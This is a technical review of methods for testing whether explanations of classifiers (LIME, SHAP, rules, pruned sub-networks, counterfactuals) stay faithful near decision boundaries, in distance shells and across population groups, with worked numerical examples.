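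Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues had fitted linear models at the boundary without using attacks five years earlier, in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*. Their method takes the k training examples of the opposite class nearest to the input and runs a binary search along the line from the input to each. It keeps the closest crossing, draws a sample around it and fits a linear model there. The search needs only class labels from the classifier, but it also needs the training data. They set k to 500 or 1,000. At 13 halvings per line, 1,000 lines would take 13,000 queries.

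They also used a measure that doesn't depend on any test sample. Starting from the input, they moved in the direction given by the explanation's coefficients and recorded how far they went before the class changed. This distance should be short if the explanation identifies the nearest part of the boundary. On each of four public data sets, the boundary-fitted model had the shortest average distance, ahead of LIME and of MAPLE, which fits a linear model to training examples that a random forest treats as similar to the input.

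MAPLE's results show that an explanation can match a classifier closely around the input but still give a poor direction for reaching the boundary. On heart-rhythm data with 279 features, MAPLE's R² was 94.7%, but moving in its direction took 8.92 units to reach the boundary, compared with 1.03 for the boundary-fitted model. On breast cancer data, its R² was 84.4%, the highest that Vlassopoulos and colleagues report for that data set, but its direction never crossed the boundary for 29.3% of the inputs.

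The boundary-fitted model had an advantage in this comparison because its sampling radius is tuned to minimise the distance to the boundary along the explanation's direction, which is also what the test measures. This could account for part of its lead over LIME, which was narrow on three of the four data sets. It less plausibly explains MAPLE's failures to cross the boundary.

Fitting at the boundary can also change the explanation a user receives. For one patient in a heart disease data set, LIME gave the number of major blood vessels a large negative influence on the predicted risk, while the boundary-fitted model gave it a large positive one. Both can be right, because LIME describes how the probability changes around the patient and the boundary-fitted model describes what separates the two classes at the nearest boundary.

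### GPEC: from boundary samples to uncertainty

Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019) combined attacks with a binary search in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*. They used attacks in both directions, as ABLE later did, and then repeatedly halved the gap between the two points until the probabilities of the two classes differed by less than a threshold such as 0.0001. They added the search because adversarial examples lie near the boundary but not on it. The search fails if a midpoint falls in a third class.

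In *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2024) adapted this procedure for GPEC, a method that estimates how uncertain a feature attribution is. They take a set of training examples and run one PGD attack on each, trying a series of radii and keeping the smallest that works. They then find the boundary point by binary search between the example and the altered version. For handwritten digits, they started from 500 examples of the class in question and 50 of each other class, which gives up to 950 boundary points. They discard an example if no attack succeeds, so the sample favours the parts of the boundary that attacks reach easily.

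GPEC assumes that nearby inputs should have similar attributions where the decision boundary is simple, but may have very different ones where it twists. A known attribution is therefore a good guide to those of its neighbours only where the boundary is simple. GPEC quantifies this reliability in three stages.

It first estimates the distance d along the boundary between each pair of boundary points, then converts d to a similarity e^(−λd), where λ is an adjustable parameter. If the boundary is flat, d is the straight-line distance, but if it winds between the two points, d is larger and the similarity is lower.

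Next, it computes a similarity k(x, x′) between two ordinary inputs x and x′ by averaging over the boundary points near each of them. For x, a boundary point m gets a weight proportional to exp(−ρ‖x − m‖²), so distant boundary points have little effect on the average.

Finally, it feeds these similarities to a Gaussian process, a regression method that returns a variance along with each prediction. For a new input x\*, the variance of one feature's attribution is

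V = k(x\*, x\*) − **k**ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹**k**.

K holds the similarities among the inputs that already have explanations, and **k** holds their similarities to x\*. The term σ² is the noise in the attributions, which can arise, for example, because LIME's output varies slightly between runs.

The formula reduces to V = 1 − s², where s is the similarity, if there is one noise-free attribution, both inputs lie on the boundary, all the weight falls on the inputs themselves, and λ = 1. If the inputs are 0.1 apart on a flat boundary, s is 0.90 and V is 0.18. If the boundary winds so much that the path between them is 0.5 long, s drops to 0.61 and V rises to 0.63, so the known attribution is much less informative even though the inputs are no farther apart.

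Hill and colleagues tested GPEC on an artificial boundary, x₂ = 2cos(10/x₁), which oscillates faster as x₁ approaches zero. GPEC's average uncertainty was highest for x₁ between −4 and 4, where the curve is most complex. Three other methods (BayesLIME, BayesSHAP and CXPlain) gave roughly the same uncertainty everywhere. A Gaussian process with an ordinary distance-based similarity gave high uncertainty only far from its training inputs.

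They had no direct measure of complexity for real data, so they simplified the classifiers by regularisation and checked whether the uncertainty fell. On German credit data, GPEC's average uncertainty fell from 2.665 to 0.250, while BayesSHAP's barely changed. The evidence from images is weaker. On handwritten digits, one kind of regularisation reduced GPEC's uncertainty by 67%, but it reduced BayesLIME's by 70%. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, GPEC's uncertainty hardly changed.

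A high GPEC value is a warning that an attribution may be unreliable. GPEC does not measure fidelity, however, and the main experiments don't check whether attributions with high values are wrong more often. In a diabetes case study, BayesLIME gave sodium little importance for five patients with low sodium levels, and GPEC's medium uncertainty was only a reason to look again. A tester could use such warnings to decide where to put extra test points.

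### Cost, access, coverage and realism

| | Two attacks (ABLE) | Line search towards real examples | Attack and binary search (GPEC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.1 to 4 seconds per explanation | Hundreds of short searches per input | 22 to 36 minutes per classifier for tables, 220 for CIFAR-10 |
| Access needed | Gradients, or outputs alone with HopSkipJump | Class labels and training data | Gradients and training data |
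| Gap between the points | Depends on the attack | As small as the tester likes | As small as the tester likes |
| Boundary covered | The part nearest one input | Crossings between one input and real examples | Crossings near the training data as a whole |
| Main threat to realism | The attack ignores what real inputs look like | Points between two real inputs may be implausible | The attack ignores what real inputs look like |

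GPEC samples the boundary once and reuses the points for every later explanation, so the methods' computing requirements are not directly comparable. GPEC's gradient attacks don't work on decision trees, so Hill and colleagues used a different sampler for them.

The line search is the natural choice for an auditor who can only query a bank's classifier and has some past applications. Vlassopoulos and colleagues kept only the closest crossing, which was enough for fitting. A tester can cover more of the boundary by keeping all the crossings, including those on sides that an attack from the same applicant would never reach. HopSkipJump is the only option in the table for a tester without any data. A tester with plenty of real data can select inputs with a small margin instead of constructing points.

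### Points that no user will submit

An attack searches for the easiest way to change the class, and nothing restricts it to inputs that could exist. In ABLE's experiments, for example, Khadka and colleagues encode categories as numbers, typically one integer per category, and then standardise them. They list three of their six data sets as having no continuous features at all. An attack on the mushroom data can therefore return an odour value a third of the way between two arbitrarily numbered smells, and the paper describes no step that rounds such values back to real categories. The noisy test points have the same defect. It is fair to question whether an explanation's failure at such points matters.

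*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) partly supports this objection. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the boundary was more strongly curved between a test image and an adversarial image than between two test images. The choice of generator therefore affects which kind of boundary the tester sees. A linear explanation would probably look worse on points made by attacks than on points from line searches between real images, even with the same explanation and classifier.

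The same experiments count against a stronger version of the objection, that adversarial examples are isolated pockets a test can safely ignore. Paiton and colleagues looked for the boundary in up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions from each image. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and with an ordinarily trained network, the changes to the image were still hard to see even in the 50th direction. The boundary is therefore close to real images across a large, connected region. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so 50 directions are a small fraction of the possible ones, and users' ordinary photographs are unlikely to differ from one another in just those ways.

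Realism depends on whether there are real examples near the point where the class changes. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) studied this with a local search that tries to change a classifier's output. They estimated each input's distance to the boundary, and measured its local data support as the distance to the 20th nearest example of the target class. Distance to the boundary predicted fairly well whether the search would succeed, and adding local support improved the prediction. Some searches crossed the boundary but ended far from any real example of the new class, which the paper calls unsupported flips.

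Their measure of support is one way to answer the objection, and there are at least two others. A tester can search between real data points, as Vlassopoulos and colleagues did. This doesn't guarantee realistic points, since a point halfway between a tenant and a homeowner describes neither. Averaging two photographs gives a double exposure, so for images they searched in the compressed space of an autoencoder, a network that reduces an image to a short code and rebuilds it. The rebuilt points look more natural, but rebuilding changed the predicted class of about 10% of their artificial flower images, and they left those images out of the evaluation. *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets* (2025) takes a related approach to tables, building its test neighbourhoods from clusters of about ten real cases each.

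Filtering by density works with any generator. The tester computes the distance from each boundary point to its 20th nearest real example, and drops the point if that distance is larger than is usual among the real examples. The filter takes little computation, but members of a small group have few neighbours, so a strict filter will discard realistic test points for exactly the people about whom the classifier had least data. Gemou and colleagues add that such distances are an imperfect stand-in for density. They also worked with the internal representations of pretrained networks, where a point in a dense region may not correspond to any plausible image or text.

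The remaining option is to keep the strange points and call the result a stress test. *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity* (Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues, 2024) does this with synthetic images for which a classifier has low confidence, picking out representative ones and explaining what drives the uncertain outputs. A stress test suits a spam filter or a fraud detector, because some users try to get past it and may well submit whatever an attack finds. But a score on unfiltered attack points does not measure how often a bank's explanations mislead applicants. Readers need to know which option the tester chose, so *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) advises reporting how the samples were generated and any constraint that kept them close to real data.

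Boundary pairs made for one version of a classifier may also no longer straddle the boundary of the next version. Gemou and colleagues kept a network's representations fixed and retrained only its final linear layer from different random starting values. In one case, accuracy varied by two percentage points across the retrained versions, while the share of inputs whose class the search could change varied by 59 percentage points.

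### Fitting and testing with the same generator

Suppose a bank approves applicants only if both their income and debt are acceptable, and one applicant is closer to refusal on income than on debt. An attack will always cross the boundary on the income side because that route is shorter. A model fitted to the resulting pairs learns a rule about income only. If the tester runs the same attack from new starting points, all the new pairs also lie on the income side, and the model scores 100% on them.

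Line searches towards 100 real refused applicants might cross the income side of the boundary 60 times and the debt side 40 times. The model gets both points right in each of the 60 income pairs. In each of the 40 debt pairs, it predicts "approve" for both points and gets one right, so it scores 160 out of 200, or 80%. The first test used new pairs, so it would have detected a model that had memorised its sample, but it could not detect a gap in what the generator produces.

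Several of the scores in this literature come from tests that were not independent of the fit. Shrestha and colleagues weighted their test points by distance in a way equivalent to LIME's own weighting, so their large sample makes the estimate precise but not independent. Vlassopoulos and colleagues measured their 97.0% fidelity on the artificial flower images using the same sample to which they had fitted the model. Laugel and colleagues avoided the problem in principle by defining the test neighbourhood after the fit and using it only for evaluation.

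A user who wants to know what separates approval from refusal is asking about a specific region, and every explanation offered for that purpose can be scored there, whatever sample it was fitted to. Vlassopoulos and colleagues argue instead that there is no single measure of fidelity for such comparisons, because it makes no sense to judge one method on a sample that another method generated. It would be unfair to rank LIME against ABLE on ABLE's pairs alone, but each explanation can be scored on points from at least two generators. A model fitted to attack pairs should also be tested on line-search pairs, and vice versa.

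The strongest check in these papers uses no generator. Vlassopoulos and colleagues assigned their artificial flowers to classes by a rule with two flat boundaries, based on petal and sepal size and colour. They trained a network that reproduced the rule almost perfectly, so they could compare each explanation's coefficients with the rule. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in direction, the boundary-fitted model averaged 0.925 against the better-matching boundary, and a version of LIME adapted to the same images averaged 0.719. The boundary-fitted model scored lower, at 0.858, against the boundary closest to the input.

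## Decomposed networks: agreement measured inside a boundary band

A score on points near the decision boundary means little without limits on how near the points must be and how much disagreement is acceptable. Lee and colleagues set both limits in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (April 2026), which is about decomposing networks rather than explaining them. They wanted to replace a trained network with several smaller ones, one for each class, and check whether the collection still behaved like the original.

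Like a short rule, a set of smaller networks is a stand-in for a classifier, and the test only compares the stand-in's outputs with the classifier's. The test therefore applies to the smaller networks even though they are not explanations in words and are no easier to read than the original.

Each part starts as a full copy of the network, but returns only the score for its own class and the highest score among the others. To classify an input, Lee and colleagues run all the parts and choose the class whose part gives its own class the highest score. Before pruning, the parts together reproduce the original network exactly. Lee and colleagues prune each part with LBMask, which leaves the weights unchanged and learns which neurons or channels to remove, aiming to remove half of them. It learns from ordinary data and from boundary points made with an attack followed by a binary search.

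Identical copies of the original network would agree with it perfectly without decomposing anything. Lee and colleagues therefore add two structural conditions. Each part must drop at least 30% of the original's units, and the units that any two parts share must make up no more than half of all the units those two parts use.

### A width and a tolerance

Write f(x) for the original's class and g(x) for the class predicted by the stand-in. The boundary neighbourhood of width τ is

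N(τ) = {x : dist(x, B) ≤ τ},

where B is the decision boundary of f and dist is the distance to the nearest point on it. This is a boundary band with its width made explicit. The conditional disagreement rate is

Dis(τ) = P(g(x) ≠ f(x) | x in N(τ)),

which is the disagreement rate among test inputs that fall inside the band. The stand-in has boundary-aware fidelity with tolerance ε and width τ if Dis(τ) ≤ ε. In the experiments, ε is 0.1, so the parts may disagree with the original on at most a tenth of the band.

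The rate depends on the width, so the two numbers should be reported together. The earlier explanation, with its threshold at 71 instead of 70, just passes with ε = 0.1 and τ = 5, but fails with τ = 4 because the rate rises to 12.5%.

### Equal margins, different distances

Because the exact distance to the boundary is intractable to compute for deep networks, as *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) notes, Lee and colleagues use the margin instead. Their working band contains the test inputs with a margin of at most κ, and they choose κ so that the band holds the 20% of inputs with the smallest margins. (Usage varies between papers. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) calls the gap between scores the "logit margin" and keeps "margin" for the distance.)

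The margin and the distance are related through the slope. If the margin shrinks at a steady rate on the way to the boundary, then

distance = margin / slope.

Suppose income is the only feature and two applicants both have a margin of 2. Near the first, the margin changes by 4 for each unit of income, so the boundary is 0.5 units away. Near the second, it changes by 0.2 per unit, so the boundary is 10 units away. A margin band with κ = 2 includes both applicants, but a distance band with τ = 1 includes only the first. A third applicant, whose margin is 6 and changes by 12 per unit, is also 0.5 units from the boundary, but the margin band excludes this applicant.

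How much this matters depends on the network. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call a network margin-consistent if ranking inputs by margin gives the same order as ranking them by distance. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every distance, some margin threshold picks out the inputs within that distance. They compared the two rankings on 32 image classifiers, using an attack to estimate the distances. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings put every pair of inputs in the same order and 0 if they agree on only half the pairs.

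Thirty of the networks scored between 0.68 and 0.85, so the margin ordered roughly 84% to 93% of pairs correctly. The other two scored 0.43 and 0.28. For those two, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict the distance ranking from the classifier's internal features, which raised the correlations to 0.62 and 0.57. All 32 classifiers had been trained to resist adversarial attacks, so the results don't show how well the margin works for an ordinarily trained network.

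Another reason to select by margin applies when the stand-in is a pruned copy of the classifier. If pruning changes each class score by at most e, the gap between any two scores changes by at most 2e, so the predicted class can change only for inputs with a margin of 2e or less. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a similar account, in which the density of margins near zero determines how many decisions change. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports that compressing a "decision encoder", a network that reaches its decision in a single pass, disproportionately changed decisions on inputs for which the full model already had low confidence. The argument doesn't apply to a rule or a small tree, because these don't inherit the classifier's scores and can be wrong where its margin is large.

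### Results for text and images

For text, Lee and colleagues used BERT-small, a language transformer, on DBPedia, which has 14 categories of encyclopedia entry, and AG News, which has four news topics. For images, they used ResNet-34, a convolutional network (CNN), and DeiT-small, a vision transformer, both on CIFAR-10.

The experiments also included other pruning methods. Wanda scores each weight by its size and the activity passing through it, then removes the lowest-scoring weights, either individually or in whole neurons. Another method keeps the neurons whose activity is most informative about the label. The table gives the results for text.

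| Data and pruning method | Disagreement in the band | Largest overlap between parts | Highest overall fidelity possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia, LBMask | 5.2% | 0.36 | 99.0% |
| DBPedia, LBMask started from the largest weights | 12.7% | 0.92 | 97.5% |
| DBPedia, Wanda, single weights | 1.0% | 0.99 | 99.8% |
| DBPedia, Wanda, whole neurons | 38.0% | 0.99 | 92.4% |
| DBPedia, most informative neurons | 34.9% | 0.87 | 93.0% |
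| AG News, LBMask | 21.3% | 0.40 | 95.8% |

The last column follows from counting disagreements inside and outside the band separately. The band holds 20% of the test inputs, so a disagreement rate of 38.0% inside it adds 7.6 percentage points to overall disagreement, and overall fidelity cannot exceed 92.4%. If the parts agreed with the original everywhere outside the band, they would reach that figure while disagreeing with it on more than a third of the inputs nearest the boundary.

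Only the first row meets all the conditions. Wanda on single weights has the lowest disagreement, but it does so by keeping almost the same weights for every class. This is a failure of the decomposition and would not count against an explanation, because testing an explanation doesn't require the parts to differ.

Disagreement also varied widely between classes, which the overall rate of 5.2% does not show. Used alone as a yes/no classifier, the best DBPedia part disagreed with the original on 1.7% of the band and the worst on 50.7%. The overall rate stays low because the final class is the one with the highest of 14 scores, and a wrong score from one part often doesn't change which class that is. But for studying how the network recognises a single class, the worst part alone is about as reliable near the boundary as a coin toss. On AG News, disagreement was spread more evenly, with every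 part between 18% and 31%.

For images, no method met all the conditions. When LBMask removed whole channels or neurons, the parts were distinct enough, but disagreement in the band stayed above the 10% limit for both networks and was higher for the CNN than for the vision transformer. Removing single weights brought the predictions closer to the original network's, but the parts were again nearly identical.

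Earlier work on decomposition used aggregate accuracy, which is a much weaker check. In *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, Pan (2021) split a smaller CNN, ResNet-20, into ten modules, one for each CIFAR-10 class. The whole network classified 87.1% of the test images correctly, and the reassembled modules 87.0%. These figures are compatible with any fidelity from 74.1% to 99.9%. At the low end, the network and the modules never make a mistake on the same image, so they disagree on 12.9% + 13.0% = 25.9% of the images. Accuracy does expose some failures, such as the drop from 85.3% to 78.6% for a deeper network, ResNet-32.

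*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) shows that the gap between accuracy and agreement occurs in practice. Pruning language models more heavily with Wanda barely changed their accuracy but steadily increased the share of changed answers. Lee and colleagues included Pan's approach among their baselines for CNNs, but the 87.0% comes from a different network, so it can't be compared directly with their boundary results.

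Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers largely preserve their behaviour near the boundary and that vision models often don't. They attribute this to vision models spreading the information about each class over many shared features. The evidence for this broad contrast is limited to one language model, which passed on one data set and failed on the other, and two vision models tested on a single data set. The vision transformer also failed, so a transformer architecture alone doesn't ensure that behaviour near the boundary is preserved.

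The choice of band may also have helped on DBPedia. A band defined as the lowest 20% of margins always holds a fifth of the inputs, however confident the classifier is. DBPedia tends to be easier for language models than AG News, so its lowest fifth probably includes many texts that the network classifies with a wide margin. This could explain part of the difference between 5.2% and 21.3%. Lee and colleagues suggest that each part's task is harder when there are only four classes, but they acknowledge that the two data sets also differ in subject, vocabulary and how finely they divide topics. Reporting κ itself, or the disagreement rate at several margins, would make the comparison easier to interpret.

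### The missing guarantee outside the band

The paper's first theorem bounds the overall disagreement rate by ε + δ, where ε limits the disagreement rate inside the band and δ limits the probability of a disagreement outside it. The proof is correct, but the bound assumes a value for δ, which testing inside the band cannot establish. It therefore doesn't follow that agreement in a small enough neighbourhood of the boundary makes two models nearly identical everywhere, as Lee and colleagues claim when they introduce the theorem.

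The DBPedia result shows how much depends on the assumption. The band contributes 0.20 × 5.2%, or about 1%, to overall disagreement. The other 80% of the inputs could contribute between 0% and 80%, so the band result alone only places overall disagreement between 1% and 81%. A figure near the top of that range is unlikely for a pruned copy of the same network, but because of how pruning changes the scores, not because of the theorem. The test set already contains inputs outside the band, and running both models on them would give an estimate of δ.

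For some small networks, a proof can replace the estimate. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) check whether a pruned network gives the same class as the original wherever the original is confident. Most networks turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, so a probability of at least c for one class implies a margin of at least ln(c / (1 − c)), or about 2.2 for c = 0.9. Their tool, VeryDiff, bounds the difference between the two networks layer by layer, then looks for an input that has at least that margin in the original network but changes class in the pruned one. If it rules out every such input in a region, δ is zero in that region for a margin band of width ln(c / (1 − c)).

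Teuber and colleagues tested the tool on networks that classify particle jets at CERN. It proved 77 equivalence statements, compared with 18 for a leading general-purpose verifier. For three of the networks, however, both tools succeeded only at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a margin of about 16, so the proofs could leave a very wide band unverified. The method also relies on the two networks having matching layers and similar weights. A short rule has no layers or weights, so someone testing an explanation will usually have to estimate δ by sampling.

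### Counting the points in the band

A second theorem concerns the step from a finite sample to the true disagreement rate. Lee and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of n independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. With 95% confidence, the error is at most

h = √(ln(40) / (2n)).

The theorem defines n as the size of the whole sample, but n should be the number of sample points in the band, because the measured rate is an average over only those points. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 inputs, of which 200 fall in the band. Then h is 0.014 with n = 10,000 and 0.096 with n = 200. If the stand-in disagrees with the classifier on 10 of the 200, the measured rate is 5%. The upper limit is then 6.4% with n = 10,000, which is within a tolerance of 10%, but 14.6% with the correct n of 200, which exceeds it.

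The experiments appear to use the right count even though the theorem states the wrong one, so the reported results seem unaffected. Lee and colleagues add 0.0115 to the DBPedia rate and 0.0348 to the AG News rate. These corrections correspond to about 14,000 and 1,520 points, which are 20% of the standard test sets of 70,000 and 7,600 texts. The corrected DBPedia rate is 6.4%, still below the limit.

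The theorem compares the true rate in the distance band with the measured rate in the margin band, as though the two bands contained the same inputs. The three applicants above show that the bands can differ. If the boundary passes close to inputs with steep slopes and large margins, the margin band excludes those inputs, however many points the tester draws. A tester can avoid the problem by claiming fidelity only for the margin band, where the sample is drawn.

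The other gap is that the algorithm, as Lee and colleagues print it, uses the same data set to learn the masks and to measure disagreement. Hoeffding's inequality requires test points that were not used to choose the stand-in. The experiments may have used separate sets, but the written procedure should require them.

### Testing the explanation's boundary as well

The definition of boundary-aware fidelity uses only the classifier's boundary, so an explanation can match the classifier all along that boundary and still give wrong answers in a separate region far from it, like the earlier rule with a false "yes" below 10. A modest uniform sample would almost certainly include points from that region, but it can easily miss a smaller one.

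Suppose applicants have an income and a debt, each spread evenly from 0 to 100. The classifier approves everyone with an income above 70. The explanation predicts approval if income is above 70, or if income is between 20 and 25 and debt is below 10. The second clause is false and covers a rectangle that takes up 0.5% of the square of possible incomes and debts. The explanation and the classifier always agree in the band where income is between 65 and 75. A uniform sample of 90 points from the whole square would miss the rectangle about 64% of the time.

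The tester can find this error quickly from the explanation. Its boundary includes the edges of the rectangle, which the tester can read from the rule. An applicant with an income of 21 and a debt of 5 is just inside the left edge, and one query to the classifier shows that the explanation's prediction there is wrong. An explanation's boundary is usually easy to locate. The tester can read the thresholds from a rule or tree, and an exact formula gives the distance from an input to a linear model's boundary. If the stand-in is a network, the tester can select inputs on which either its margin or the original's is small.

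Together, the two boundaries enclose every possible error. On a path from an input where f and g disagree to one where they agree, at least one of the two outputs must change, so the path crosses the classifier's boundary or the explanation's. If f and g agree at every point within some distance of both boundaries, they agree everywhere. (This assumes that the inputs form one connected range and that at least one of the two has a boundary. "Always approve" and "always refuse" have none and disagree on everything.)

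That result requires complete knowledge of both boundaries, and a tester usually knows only parts of the classifier's. If the roles in the example were reversed, the classifier would approve the applicants in the small rectangle and the explanation would mention only the threshold at 70. The rectangle's edges would then be part of the classifier's boundary, but the explanation would not indicate where they are, and searches starting near an income of 70 would find the boundary there instead. The tester therefore needs some points elsewhere, drawn uniformly or from real applicants, and scored separately from the points near the two boundaries. A uniform sample would need 598 points to have a 95% chance of including at least one in the rectangle.

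## Distance shells and population groups: fidelity by region

A boundary band groups test inputs by how close they are to the decision boundary, but users may care more about other groupings. A refused applicant may want to know how much her circumstances can change before the explanation stops holding, and a regulator may ask whether explanations are as reliable for women as for men. Researchers have therefore scored explanations by distance from an input and by population group, and have written algorithms that search for the region where a given explanation holds.

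### Counterfactual examples scored by distance

A counterfactual example is an input close to the explained one that the classifier puts in another class. For a refused applicant, it might be the same person with a higher income, whom the bank would approve. The example always matches the classifier at that one point, because its label is the classifier's own output. It gives no prediction for other inputs, so a tester has to add a rule for extending it to them before measuring fidelity.

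*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2020) introduced DiCE, which searches for several counterfactuals at once that belong to the desired class, stay close to the original input and differ from one another. The class term in its objective drops to zero once the classifier gives the desired class a probability of about 0.73, so the examples need not be extreme.

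The rule they added is a one-nearest-neighbour model, which gives each new input the class of the closest example in a set containing only the original input and up to ten counterfactuals. They tested it on 1,000 random points in each of three balls around the original input, with radii of 0.5, 1 and 2 median absolute deviations (MAD), a measure of a feature's typical spread. The four datasets covered incomes (Adult), loans (LendingClub and German credit) and criminal defendants (COMPAS).

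Few of the nearby points belonged to the counterfactual class, so Mothilal and colleagues mainly reported F1 for that class. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of predicted approvals that are real, and recall, the share of real approvals that the model predicts. On Adult, with four counterfactuals and a radius of 0.5 MAD, the nearest-neighbour model scored 0.44 and LIME scored 0.19. The nearest-neighbour model also beat LIME at larger radii and with more counterfactuals. The main exception was LendingClub, where the model with ten counterfactuals scored below LIME at 0.5 MAD because its recall was low, although its precision was 0.61 compared with LIME's 0.19.

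This is a good result for so few examples, since LIME fitted each of its lines to 5,000 points. But an F1 of 0.44 is hard to judge on its own. If 28% of the test points belonged to the counterfactual class, a model that always predicted that class would also score 0.44. The test also gives little support to DiCE's emphasis on diversity, because counterfactuals made without the diversity term mostly scored about the same.

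The three balls are nested, so the score for the largest includes points from the smaller ones. Separate shells would show more clearly where an explanation starts to fail. A tester who has disagreement rates for two balls can recover the rate in the shell between them:

shell rate = (outer rate − s × inner rate) / (1 − s),

where s is the share of the outer ball's points that fall in the inner ball. With one continuous feature, half the points within 2 MAD are also within 1 MAD. If the disagreement rate is 4% within 1 MAD and 10% within 2 MAD, it is 16% in the shell between them. The formula doesn't work for F1, which is not an average over points.

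The radius also applies only to the continuous features. Mothilal and colleagues drew the categorical ones at random from all their possible values. Adult has two continuous features and six categorical ones, and a random draw changes more than four of the six on average. Even the smallest ball therefore contains people whose occupation, education and marital status differ from those of the original person. This may be one reason the comparison with LIME changed so little with distance.

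### Does a nearest-neighbour model resemble a reader?

Mothilal and colleagues present the nearest-neighbour model as a best case for how a user might rationally extrapolate from the examples, but a simple case suggests otherwise. Suppose a bank approves applicants with incomes above 70, the applicant earns 60, and the counterfactual is the same applicant earning 71. The nearest-neighbour model puts its boundary halfway between the two examples, at 65.5, so it predicts approval at 67, which few people would expect after reading "you would have been approved at 71".

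For incomes from 45 to 75, the nearest-neighbour model is wrong on 15% of the range, whereas a reader who takes 71 as the threshold is wrong on about 3%. A counterfactual at 80 would give the model a perfect score, because the midpoint would fall exactly on the bank's threshold. The test can therefore give worse advice a higher score, since an applicant who followed this counterfactual would raise her income by twice as much as necessary.

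With many features, a reader could easily do worse than the model. The model uses every difference between two applicants, while a person might notice that income changed in three of the four counterfactuals and ignore the rest. Dembinsky and colleagues call testing with people the gold standard for whether explanations help them, but add that ratings vary with the task and with participants' cultural background. Mothilal and colleagues left such a study to future work. Until someone does one, their scores measure the fidelity of counterfactuals combined with one particular way of reading them.

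### Fidelity gaps between groups

One of DiCE's counterfactuals for a COMPAS defendant changed only her race, from African-American to Caucasian, and the classifier then predicted that she would not reoffend. If a classifier treats groups differently, a simple explanation of it may fit one group better than another.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this with two kinds of fidelity gap. If F is the overall fidelity and Fⱼ the fidelity for members of group j, then

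largest shortfall = the maximum of F − Fⱼ over all groups,

mean gap = the average of |Fⱼ − Fₖ| over all pairs of groups.

The largest shortfall shows how misleading the average is for the worst-served group. The mean gap shows how much groups differ in general.

They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each of four data sets: Adult, and three others used to predict whether law students pass the bar exam, whether intensive-care patients die, and whether defendants reoffend. The groups were men and women in Adult and the intensive-care data, five racial groups in the law student data, and two racial groups in the defendant data. None of the models received the group as a feature.

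Balagopalan and colleagues explained the predictions with LIME, SHAP, a small decision tree and a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature. The tree and the GAM each explain the classifier as a whole. The table gives both gaps for the neural networks, in percentage points. Fidelity here is the share of cases in which the explanation predicts the same class as the classifier.

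| Data | LIME: shortfall, mean gap | GAM: shortfall, mean gap | Tree: shortfall, mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6.9, 20.6 | 0.8, 2.4 | 1.1, 3.4 |
| Law students | 21.4, 12.2 | 13.5, 7.3 | 11.5, 7.4 |
| Intensive care | 0.8, 1.4 | 1.2, 2.2 | 1.1, 2.0 |
| Defendants | 0.9, 2.4 | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.9, 2.3 |

The gaps are large for the law students and for LIME on Adult, and small elsewhere. They are mostly smaller for the logistic regressions, probably because a simple explanation can approximate a linear classifier more easily.

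The worst-served group is not always the minority. With two groups, the shortfall equals the mean gap times the better-served group's share of the test set. For LIME on Adult, dividing the shortfall by the mean gap (6.9 / 20.6) gives a share of about one third. Women make up about a third of the Adult data, so the explanations were less faithful for men. An appendix to *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* lists the worst-served group for each of 16 combinations of data, classifier and global explanation. The worst-served group was the largest in seven cases, the smallest in six and a racial group of intermediate size in three.

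The size of the gap also depends on the choice of measure. When Balagopalan and colleagues used AUC, which is unaffected by a misplaced cut-off, LIME's mean gap on Adult fell from 20.6 points to 3.0.

SHAP had no fidelity gap between groups, but the scoring method guaranteed this result. SHAP divides a prediction among the features so that their contributions add up to the classifier's output at the explained input. According to the appendix, Balagopalan and colleagues scored local explanations only at that input, where SHAP is exact for everyone. Gaps appeared when they restricted SHAP to fewer features. LIME's scores also come from single points, so they can't reveal a misplaced boundary.

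### How an average hides a misplaced boundary

Suppose 10% of the bank's applicants belong to group B. The classifier approves members of B with incomes above 60 and everyone else above 70, because it uses a postcode that only members of B share. The explanation is "approve above 70". If incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups, the explanation is wrong for 10% of group B and nobody else, so its overall fidelity is 99%.

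A boundary test can also dilute the error. In the band within 5 of each group's threshold, the explanation is wrong for half the members of B and none of the others. Only a tenth of the applicants in the band belong to B, so the pooled disagreement rate is 5%. The tester has to divide the band by group to find the 50% rate for B.

This explanation also conceals unequal treatment. The classifier approves 40% of group B and 30% of the others, but the explanation implies that it approves 30% of both. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, the approval gap according to the explanation minus the true gap equals the difference between the two groups' average signed errors. Wrong approvals and wrong refusals cancel in a signed error, so an explanation can give the correct approval gap and still have much lower fidelity for one group.

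A fidelity gap between two groups can arise because more of one group lies near the boundary, even when the explanation is equally accurate there for both. If 30% of men and 10% of women fall in the boundary band, and the explanation disagrees with the classifier on a tenth of each group's members inside the band and on none outside it, overall disagreement is 3% for men and 1% for women. Comparing the groups within the band shows whether the explanation also misplaces the boundary more for one group than for the other.

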